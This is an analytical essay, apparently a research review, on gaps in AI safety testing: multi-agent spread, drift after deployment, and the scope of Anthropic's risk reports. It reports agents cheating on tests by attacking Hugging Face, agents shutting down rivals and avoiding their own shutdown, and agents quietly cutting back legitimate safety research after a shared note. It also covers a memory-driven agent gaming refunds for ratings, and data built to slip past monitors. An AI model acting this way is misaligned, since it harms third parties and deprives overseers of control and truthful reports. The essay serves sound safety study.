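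The same runs could not have shown what happened once these agents found one another, because an agent without peers cannot pass on a technique, adopt one from another agent, or point to what other agents are doing.

A test between these extremes, with one real agent among scripted peers that propose something forbidden, might have helped. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes it had made its agents more willing to defer to other agents by training them to work under a coordinating agent. The test could measure this deference by estimating how likely an agent is to join in, but it would not show how many other agents each one that joined would reach.

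OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes the research model as a prototype that the company never intended to release. A developer that runs its full set of safety tests only on models it is about to release would not have run them on this one.

The incident also undermines single-agent tests. When 1,200 agents exchange solutions, ExploitGym no longer measures what one agent can do alone. The first section's calculation from 21 clean runs assumed that the runs were independent. If the agents in those runs can communicate, 21 clean results may provide little more evidence than one. The problem has also appeared outside OpenAI. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate runs of its cybersecurity tests.

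None of this shows how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using versions of the models that refuse fewer hacking requests. Customers' agents work under different conditions, and few are given a series of unsolvable hacking challenges.

### Two episodes inside Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which raised the company's rating of misalignment risk to "low", describes smaller incidents of a similar kind. In one, Anthropic set several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems and accidentally gave them a common workspace. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the agents shared files, tools and a limited number of calls to outside software. They shut down other agents that were using these resources and tried to avoid being shut down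 themselves. Anthropic did not explain how they did this.

In the translation experiment, the agents had incompatible instructions, so some conflict was almost inevitable. The mathematics problems were compatible, and the agents became rivals only because they shared resources. Their behaviour can be explained without assuming that they valued survival, since shutting down a rival frees resources for an agent's own problem and prevents the rival from shutting it down before it finishes. Anthropic saw the behaviour as an example of models taking destructive steps to reach a goal that people had given them. A normal test, in which each agent has its own workspace, could not have revealed this behaviour because there would have been no other agents to shut down.

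In the other episode, Anthropic assigned several agents to safety research that involved finding examples of training data that would make a model misaligned but look harmless to monitors. One agent accepted that the research was legitimate but was uneasy about helping to get data past safety monitoring, according to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). It decided to stop looking for new methods and only improve existing ones, and it recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Agents that read the note also limited themselves to improving existing methods.

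The automated scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found out why. 凤凰网 says the agents refused the task altogether, but thezvi quotes Anthropic's term, "partial refusals", which fits better because the agents kept working on older methods.

Mowshowitz, who writes that blog, doubts that Anthropic should want a model to agree readily to such a request, and considers the silence a bigger problem than the refusal. That seems right, although the agents did not exactly hide their decision, since they wrote it where any researcher could have read it. It is more worrying that one agent's doubt became the policy of several agents without any person approving it, because a worse decision could have spread the same way.

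A test of one agent could have shown how often the model has doubts about this kind of work, but not whether other agents adopt those doubts. A model can also change course because of notes it has left for itself, but here agents adopted another agent's decision. In the calculation of how a habit spreads, a notebook that everyone reads is close to the worst case, because each agent that picks up the habit exposes the whole group to it by writing a single line.

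### Do safer agents make a safer group?

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested the expectation that a group behaves better when each of its members does, using 1,584 simulations of groups of AI agents. "Iatrogenesis" is the medical term for harm that a treatment causes. Fukui is a psychiatrist who has treated sexual offenders for over twenty years, and some of those offenders learned to talk convincingly about remorse without changing how they acted.

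The first study consisted of 150 simulations with ten agents each. Fukui varied how many of the ten were instructed to behave in an aligned way, and scored each group on an index of harmful collective behaviour. Groups with more instructed agents did better by 1.84 standard deviations in English, but worse by 0.77 in Japanese.

A second study extended the design to 16 languages and 1,174 simulations. The instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight languages, and increased it or made no difference in the other eight. In a third study, of 180 simulations, Fukui tried to fix the problem by telling some agents to think as individuals, but those agents became the main source of harmful behaviour. The last 80 simulations compared three model families. The benefit in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

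The English result is strong. The Japanese result is weaker. It did not hold for every model, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.038). The count of eight languages includes some in which the instructions had no effect, and only those in which they did harm support the claim that safety measures can backfire. The instructions were part of the prompt, so the results may not apply to models that learned to behave well in training. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were also far from the strongest available by 2026.

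The study also may not show an effect of groups, because the same instructions might affect a single agent differently in Japanese too. In that case, a good single-agent test in Japanese would catch the problem, and developers would only have to test in more languages. To show that the group is responsible, a researcher has to compare it with one agent that faces the same choices under the same instructions. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues that comes closer to this. It compared organisations of AI agents with the underlying model acting alone, and found that the organisations often behaved less ethically.

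Even on a cautious reading, Fukui's experiments suggest that a developer who improves each agent's scores, and confirms in English that groups improve too, cannot assume that groups improve everywhere the product is sold.

### How far tests of groups can close the gap

Evaluators could test agents in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. There are 1,001 ways to make up a group of ten agents from five models. Ten agents also form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be in contact, there are about 35 trillion possible networks. The 1,200 agents on the OpenAI message board formed 719,400 pairs.

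Testers can estimate whether a bad habit would spread among agents without trying every arrangement, just as epidemiologists can judge whether a disease will spread without mapping every contact. They can measure how likely an agent is to join when one, five or fifty peers propose something forbidden. Companies that deploy the agents can count how many others each one reaches. Multiplying the two gives a first estimate, and suggests limiting the number of agents that can read the same message as a practical safeguard.

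Such an estimate is least useful near the tipping point. If an agent joins in 10 of 500 test runs, the measured rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 percent. The habit could then start to grow when each agent reaches anywhere from about 27 to 100 others. A company whose agents each reach 60 others would not know whether the habit would grow.

Tests of whole groups can settle more if the groups are large enough. Suppose each joiner in real use reaches 75 agents and produces 1.5 new joiners on average. An outbreak that starts from one agent still has about a 42 percent chance of dying out by luck. One trial in which the habit dies out is therefore only modest evidence that it cannot spread. Ten independent trials with that result would be very strong evidence, since luck would produce all ten less than twice in 10,000 attempts. If the tester has only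 30 agents, though, no joiner can reach 75 others. The habit would die out in nearly every trial, and those results would be little evidence about the larger network.

Tests of groups and tests of separate agents also give different results about what a model can do. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266. Independent agents found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and searched less of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods. A developer who tested only independent agents would therefore have a fair idea of how productive the model was in that code, but a poor idea of which vulnerabilities it would find.

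A more basic limit is that testers choose the scenario. Anthropic designed the translation experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so the test reproduced a known problem. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. In light of the Hugging Face attack, Anderson thinks this finding may be a sign that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Researchers have to guess which ideas would spread, whereas the OpenAI agents came up with one that suited their situation.

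Many real groups will also contain agents that no single tester controls. A shop's agent may negotiate with agents from three suppliers, each built on a different company's model and given private instructions. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. This variety would make them less likely to all fail at once, but it also means that a developer's tests of its model with copies of itself leave out much of what the model will encounter.

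Making tests larger and more realistic also makes them more dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face and the coordination among copies of Mythos 5 both happened during evaluations. A tester who gives thousands of agents real tools and lets them communicate may cause the event the test was meant to predict. It is safer to start with small groups in closed environments and increase one thing at a time, such as the number of agents or the number of messages they can read. Researchers can then look for the point at which behaviour changes, and would have some grounds for forbidding networks larger than any they have tested.

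## How can a model change after it has passed its tests?

A test result describes the model on the day of the test, whether the tester examines one agent or a thousand. People may then use that model for months, and post-deployment value drift can happen in four ways. The model can drift within a single long conversation or task, or it can act on memories and notes from earlier ones. Further training can alter the model itself. Finally, the safeguards, software and people around the model can change while the model stays the same.

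Only further training changes the model's weights. In the other three cases, a tester who reran the original tests on the same weights would get much the same results, even if the model was behaving quite differently in deployment.

### Drift within a long conversation or task

A language model reads the whole conversation each time it adds to it. The conversation usually begins with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and goal. This prompt makes up much of the text early on, but after hours of work it may be a few hundred words among a hundred thousand. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues hypothesized that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the prompt.

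Imitation may add to the problem, because models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, including patterns in their own earlier actions. A small departure from the goal at one step therefore becomes an example for the next. *Technical Report* (Arike et al., 2025) found evidence of this in agents, which became more prone to continuing such patterns as the text grew longer.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models. An agent invests money for a fictional hedge fund, and its system prompt tells it to maximise profit. News and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. No stock serves both goals, so the researchers could measure drift by where the agent put the money:

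drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) ÷ total budget

An agent scores 0 if everything it holds is in the right stocks and 1 if everything is in the wrong ones. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted, but the newer ones showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a 30-step run in which it drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and generally made it worse over the next ten steps. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason in writing before they act, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

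Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 had both passed the first test, so an assessor could not have used it to tell which would go wrong after a handover. A company that upgraded its model in the middle of a project would create a similar situation. However, the handover results all start from one GPT-4o-mini run, and most models' behaviour varied a lot between attempts, so the results show that models can inherit drift but not how often they do.

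A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. This matters for loss of control because a person who redirects an agent halfway through a task relies on it to notice the change.

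Menon and colleagues also checked whether a simpler test could predict resistance to drift. They gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user's first message, then counted how often the models followed the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed it every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it was among the models that drifted most easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user. A model's obedience to the system prompt at the start of a task therefore poorly predicted how well it would keep to its goal later.

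### Drift in a model's character

Other researchers study persona drift, in which a model departs from the character its developer trained it to have. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions from volunteers. They copied one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A fresh model typically says it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python and explain why.

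A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant's manner. To rule out an effect of length alone, the researchers compared these scores with those after meaningless filler text of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed.

Across the 57 sessions, such drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, rather than building up over hours. A fairly short test on real work might therefore catch most of it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because different grading models' scores for the whole collection differed even on its direction. The drift is also a change of manner, such as expressing a liking for Python, and not a loss of control.

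Persona drift can be more serious in other kinds of conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked inside three open models for a pattern of activity that tracks how closely a model is acting as its usual assistant. They simulated 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns each. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

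In a separate experiment, models that had moved further from the assistant character were more likely to comply with a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The link is only moderate partly because some of the alternative characters were harmless.

The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in how far a model was from its usual character, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had just moved. This suggests that much of the drift is a response to the latest message, so a tester could reproduce some of it without a long conversation first. But the tester has to think of such messages in advance, whereas real users arrive at them through the conversation.

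### Change through memory and self-written notes

Drift within a conversation normally ends when the conversation does, but many agents keep a memory between tasks. After a task, the agent or its software records what happened or what seemed to work. When a later task looks similar, the software adds that note to the text the model reads. The model may then follow the note even where it doesn't fit, and the result may be saved to memory as another example.

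In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and summarized its experience as strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
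| Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and nobody had tried to corrupt the agent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to only 66.9 percent. However, comparing some memory with none cannot separate the effect of what the strategies say from the effect of adding any text about coding. A control with neutral notes of the same length would have helped.

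In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, affect actions where they do not belong. For instance, an agent that remembers that a user is thrifty when booking hotels might also choose the cheapest backup settings for a company's database. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories worsened the settings in 38 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories used as a control, so the content of the memories clearly mattered. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to stress the models, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

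Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable up to round 50 but had collapsed by round 60, so a tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable agent. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings and began to act on that conclusion.

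In another test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. In one case, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance, so the agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models took harmful shortcuts of this kind in more than 60 percent of cases, and never did so without the memories. This is good evidence that the memories caused the behaviour, but because the researchers chose them, the test doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate such memories by itself.

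Agents can store tools as well as notes. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be unsafe in the second. For example, a model might write a program to unpack files and later use it on an archive built to overwrite important files. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. Some tools were faulty, while others were sound but lacked a check that the second task required. A test of the first task alone would not reveal the missing check, because the tool works as intended there.

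### Change through further training

Developers keep training their models after testing them, and customers may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples for a particular purpose. Each round of training adjusts the weights to improve performance on the new examples. If those examples never reward the model for refusing a harmful request, the adjustments can weaken its tendency to refuse without anyone intending it.

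Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the new task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on insecure code also made them misbehave in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code and then tested only its programming would miss this misbehavior.

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples, while Shao and colleagues asked whether safety also declines when a model produces its own training material. They trained two small Qwen models for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Every ten steps, they measured how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The share of safe responses declined gradually over the whole run, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly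 harmful.

One of the Absolute-Zero models ended with 59.5 percent of its responses safe. Further safety training raised this only to 62.75 percent, still below its starting level. So a developer who finds the damage late may not be able to repair it easily.

Some of these models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as careful assistants. They had less safety training to lose, so their decline is weak evidence about a finished product. But safety also fell in a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had already had assistant training, and in an agent trained to operate a computer. Before the agent trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

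All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a large developer would normally mix safety examples into its training. The experiments show that learning a harmless skill can make a model less safe if developers take no steps to preserve its safety, but they do not measure the rate at which commercial models deteriorate.

### Change around a model that stays the same

The consequences of a model's behaviour can change with its surroundings, even if its goals and habits stay the same. For example, the software that organises its work can change. Shao and colleagues improved a coding agent over 20 rounds using a program that automatically searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. The agent began by writing a single answer, but in the best version the program found, it wrote three and chose among them.

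Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, even though the underlying model was the same. The final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Ying and colleagues' experiments with missing rules also showed that the software around a model can determine what it does, but here the change came from an attempt to improve the product, and nothing about the new arrangement looked unsafe.

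People and safeguards can change too. Carlucci and colleagues worked out how this might happen inside a typical AI company where a coding agent writes much of the software.

One concern is that when the company replaces the agent's model, monitors tuned to the old model may check for the wrong signs from the day the new one arrives. Even if the new model passed all its own tests, those tests did not cover how it works with monitors built for the old one. Employees may also start using the new model internally before all the tests are complete.

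Tests and baselines can also come to reflect the agent's own judgement. The company adds the agent's code to the shared codebase, which the agent then reads to learn how things are done. Over months, the agent also writes more of the tests and documentation that people use to tell normal code from suspicious code. Suppose it tends to leave out a certain security check. At first a reviewer notices, because all the older code includes the check. A year later, most of the code leaves it out and the agent's own tests do not cover it, so the reviewer sees nothing unusual, even though the agent's habit has not changed.

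Several safeguards may also weaken together. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code with no more time. Each decision can be sensible by itself, but the effects multiply. If four independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard loosens until it misses 30 percent, 81 in 10,000 do.

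Carlucci and colleagues based their analysis on public documents and report no field data. They describe how work is supposed to happen in a generic company, and they say that only a developer's own records could confirm whether these patterns occur. Their account is therefore a reasoned list of things to check, and it cannot show that safeguards at any particular company have weakened.

### Would training have revealed the problem?

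In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that a model is highly unlikely to behave in misaligned ways in deployment if the same kind of behaviour never appeared in training. The claim is part of a case against severe misalignment that is "pervasive", meaning that it shows up across a wide range of situations. Anthropic separately considers misalignment with a narrow trigger, and is less confident that its expected harm is low.

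There are two good reasons to take the claim seriously. First, Anthropic has seen no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways. Second, when it deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic has become less confident in the second reason since the attack on Hugging Face.

On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment of this kind is very unlikely, but finds this argument hard for an outsider to evaluate. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice every warning. The company discovered that its models had hacked real websites during an evaluation only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. If behaviour can go unnoticed in test records, then not having seen it in training is weaker evidence that it never occurred there.

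Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could begin with mostly benign motives, pass its tests honestly and then develop dangerous goals while in use. The change might start with a rare situation that testing never included, such as an unusually ambitious task with real resources, and then spread to other copies through shared code or memory. The paper describes this as the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers, but quite unlikely with current models because they are not reliable or stealthy enough.

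Anthropic's claim holds up fairly well for drift within a conversation. Developers train models on long tasks, and persona drift in coding sessions appears early, so training should offer many chances to see it. The handover experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the newer models looked steady until they inherited a history that their ordinary test did not contain.

For models with memory, whether the claim holds depends largely on how broadly one defines a "kind" of behaviour. No one would see a customer-service agent's refund habit in training if the agent had not yet met the customer who prompted it. But developers do see models pursue high scores at the expense of what people want, and the refund habit is an example of that. The claim holds under this broad definition, but it is less useful, because an assessor who knows that a model sometimes games its ratings cannot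 tell from this which agents will learn to do so, or when.

A customer who fine-tunes a model creates a new model, which Anthropic's claim about its own training does not cover. Someone would have to monitor the customer's training for the argument to apply again.

The claim still holds when a model's surroundings change, but it is much less reassuring. The coding model in Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment already complied with many harmful requests before anyone reorganised its work, so the weakness was visible, and the reorganisation made the model comply far more often. And when a company's own tests come to miss the same problems that an agent misses, the agent may do nothing in deployment that it did not also do in training.

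### What longer and repeated tests can reach

Testers can detect much of the drift within a conversation by making tests longer and more varied. Ding and colleagues copied a session at a chosen point, questioned the copy and then discarded it, so their questions could not affect the original session. With users' consent, a developer could do the same with recorded sessions from real use. It could also start a new model from histories in which an older model had gone wrong. These tests would still not cover situations that have not yet arisen.

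Tests of memory need more careful design, because an agent's work changes while its memory grows. If it behaves worse in June than in January, the cause could be its memory or harder requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) separates the two by giving an agent the same test tasks with increasing amounts of its accumulated memory. The memory is read-only during the test, so taking the test does not alter it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) instead uses mixtures of correct and misleading memories that cover 36 types of risk.

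A developer can test how a model responds to stored memories, but each customer's agent builds up its own. Suppose 10,000 agents are in use and one in 1,000 has learned a harmful rule. If the developer tests copies of 100 agents chosen at random, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the sample includes any of the ten affected agents. To find the affected agents that the sample misses, someone has to monitor what agents do and which notes they write.

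Further training is the easiest change to test for, because whoever trains the model can rerun the original tests on the new weights. They should compare the result with the version that first passed as well as the previous version. Suppose each update lowers the share of safe responses by half a percentage point, and each test uses 400 requests. Chance alone can shift such a score by two or three points, so a comparison with the previous version would rarely reveal a problem. After 20 updates the share would have fallen by ten points, and a comparison with the original would probably show it. However, anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it without running any tests, and the original developer may never see the result.

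A company can learn almost nothing about changes in its own practices by repeating a model's tests, since an unchanged model will score the same whether or not its reviewers have stopped paying attention. Rerunning the tests with the current software and monitors in place would help after a model swap. To detect slower changes, the company has to monitor the work itself. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated, how long people take to act on an alert, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle. The company would also need to keep some tests that people wrote without the agent's help, so that it could still check the agent's work independently.

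## How do today's risk reports and rules treat pathways they do not test?

A developer that has tested a model still has to decide what to assume about the dangers its tests do not reach. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives some of those dangers their own place in the calculation. The company starts with the catastrophic harm it expects from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2, its two most capable models at the time, after allowing for the harm its safeguards would prevent. It divides this total into three parts:

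total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from engineered misalignment

The eight pathways come from the February report. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose. The other two parts cover unintended misalignment.

Anthropic further divides the risk through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is context-dependent if only a narrow trigger brings it out, and pervasive otherwise. For each type, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

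In an invented example, a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, misalignment would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards would miss 5 percent of that harm. The risk is then 5 units (0.1 × 1,000 × 0.05). Tests of the model mostly provide evidence about the 10 percent chance, while the 5 percent miss rate depends on the company's monitoring and security.

| Part of the total | What Anthropic claims about it | Would safeguards mitigate the harm? |
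|---|---|---|
| Eight pathways, known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Eight pathways, unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Eight pathways, unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Any other pathway | Risk is low, because the threat modelling is sufficient | No separate claim |
| Engineered misalignment | Risk is low | No separate claim |

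The claims about the eight pathways take up about 36 pages, while those about the last two rows take up about two pages. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the division an accounting identity. In his view it is true by definition but hard to use, because he does not know how anyone would add up the expected harm. The division still shows how much of the conclusion depends on those two pages.

### The argument that other pathways add little

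Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that its eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each pathway, it believes that harm is unlikely or that it would notice and respond in time.

The obvious criticism is that this provides little evidence about pathways nobody at the company has thought of. Failing to think of a ninth pathway is some evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50 percent chance that an important ninth pathway exists. If the search would have found it 60 percent of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the chance to 29 percent. If the search would have found it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 percent.

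We can judge the search partly by comparing its list with what has since gone wrong. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, does not closely match any of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz argues that much of the harm in the events at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the company's training process, and that such damage can distort safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage. A corrupted training process could also make a later catastrophe more likely, which is the only reason the eight pathways are on Anthropic's list. This weakens a reply Anthropic could make, that its list covers routes to catastrophe and these events were not catastrophic.

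Mowshowitz also objects more generally that the list is like a test set in machine learning, which is informative only if nobody prepared for its questions. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each, so its success with those eight is a poor guide to how it would cope with a surprise. He considers the list useful and necessary, but not sufficient for the role Anthropic gives it.

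The list also determines what Anthropic counts as "severe" misalignment, which it defines as misalignment that could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Misalignment that could do great harm by another route would therefore not count as severe, and the company's claims about unknown severe misalignment would not cover it.

Anthropic's monitoring depends less on the list. Its automated monitors check for anything that contributes to the eight pathways, and also for deception, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. An unlisted pathway that involved any of these could still raise an alarm. Mowshowitz would add a category for behaviour the monitor cannot explain, since that category is the most likely to catch a pathway nobody has described.

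### Engineered misalignment

Anthropic says the risk from engineered misalignment is low because it would be difficult to plant a dangerous flaw in a model without the company noticing, and because few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz points out a gap in the argument about motive. Someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to cover up one team's mistakes, and the model might learn to cover up mistakes in general.

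Mowshowitz also points out that a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the total is at least low, so Anthropic cannot be right to suggest that its arguments probably still support "very low". The contradiction disappears if Anthropic was using "low" loosely, but a scale with only a few verbal ratings is not much use if the same word has two meanings.

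### How the scope has changed since February

Anthropic's February report covered unlisted pathways in a section called "Other pathways", which followed the eight listed ones and ran to no more than two pages. The report's four main claims concerned the company's prior expectations, its alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and the model's limited ability to reason and act without being noticed. They did not include a claim that the list of pathways was complete. By August, completeness had become a numbered claim, which at least lets critics see and dispute it.

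The definition of sabotage narrowed between February and August. The February definition included a model "inadvertently" altering safety research, and the report mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. The August definition drops "inadvertently", and the analysis excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Yet a mistake that makes an unsafe model look safe would mislead the company as much as a lie would.

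Anthropic also said in February that it gives priority to versions of the threat that could greatly increase the probability of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. That is a sensible way to choose what to study first, but many small effects can add up. Ten pathways that each raised the probability by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each is far below the example threshold.

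Anthropic has been open about some of these limits. Three days after publishing its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that certain statements about risk applied to failures like those already found in that model, not to "all future alignment risks". In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says the company chose the word "sabotage" for its pilot report to limit the report's scope to the kinds of misalignment that AI safety researchers discuss most. A narrow scope made sense for a first attempt at such an argument, but readers could mistake a rating for those pathways for a rating of loss of control as a whole.

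An outside review does not necessarily widen a risk report's scope. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument is coherent, but they would probably need to see how the company uses its models to discover a missing pathway.

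### Harm that no part of the total includes

The total includes only harm from misaligned computations, so the part for other pathways does not include gradual disempowerment. Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out Claude's intended character.

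In the earlier example, an honest, obedient model drafts a country's laws. Nobody would object to the computations behind any one of its bills, so its contribution to the total is zero, however much influence citizens lose. Even if Anthropic proved that the eight pathways were the only ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe, the proof would not address this loss of influence.

In February, Anthropic did include delegation in its analysis, as a factor that makes sabotage more likely. It considered serious harm very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. It did not treat the loss of oversight as a harm in itself.

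The August report also leaves labour-market disruption out of its threat models. Anthropic refers readers to its economic research team, its published data on how people use AI, and its policy proposals. This is reasonable, because economists are better placed than model testers to study employment. But the company does not use that research in its rating of catastrophic risk, so even a sharp fall in the demand for human labour would not change the rating.

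The misalignment analysis is also limited to existing models. It covers ways they could make later models misaligned, but includes no forecast for more capable models. Its coverage ended on 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5.

### Where loss of human control enters instead

Anthropic discusses the loss of human control over society in a separate threat model, about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic describes three dangers. Rapid progress could shift power within and between countries, such as if an authoritarian government built a growing lead in AI. AI systems with dangerous goals could use the technology they develop to do unlimited harm, up to "humanity losing control over civilization entirely". And AI that automates AI research could speed up progress so much that many other risks arrive at once.

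The shift of power within a country overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but in Anthropic's account humanity as a whole loses control because AI systems have dangerous goals. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks unlimited harm can happen without dangerous goals or extreme acceleration.

Anthropic says it has no agreed estimate of how likely these outcomes are. It considers them at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in important fields. It is most concerned about the version in which AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

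As an early warning, the company uses a much lower threshold, which is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Unlike the thresholds in ordinary model tests, this one concerns the pace of progress across a whole company or field. Measuring it requires records of how capabilities have grown over time and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of more staff, more computing power and better ideas.

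In August, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR could not settle the question even with extensive access to non-public data, which suggests that a company could pass such a threshold well before anyone was sure of it.

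The evidence about other fields is even more limited. For robotics, Anthropic relied on one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10 percent.

Developers can change their thresholds. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. The August report explains changes to the threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but stays below the threshold. If so, a company may well respond to a pathway that its policy does not mention, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

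### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

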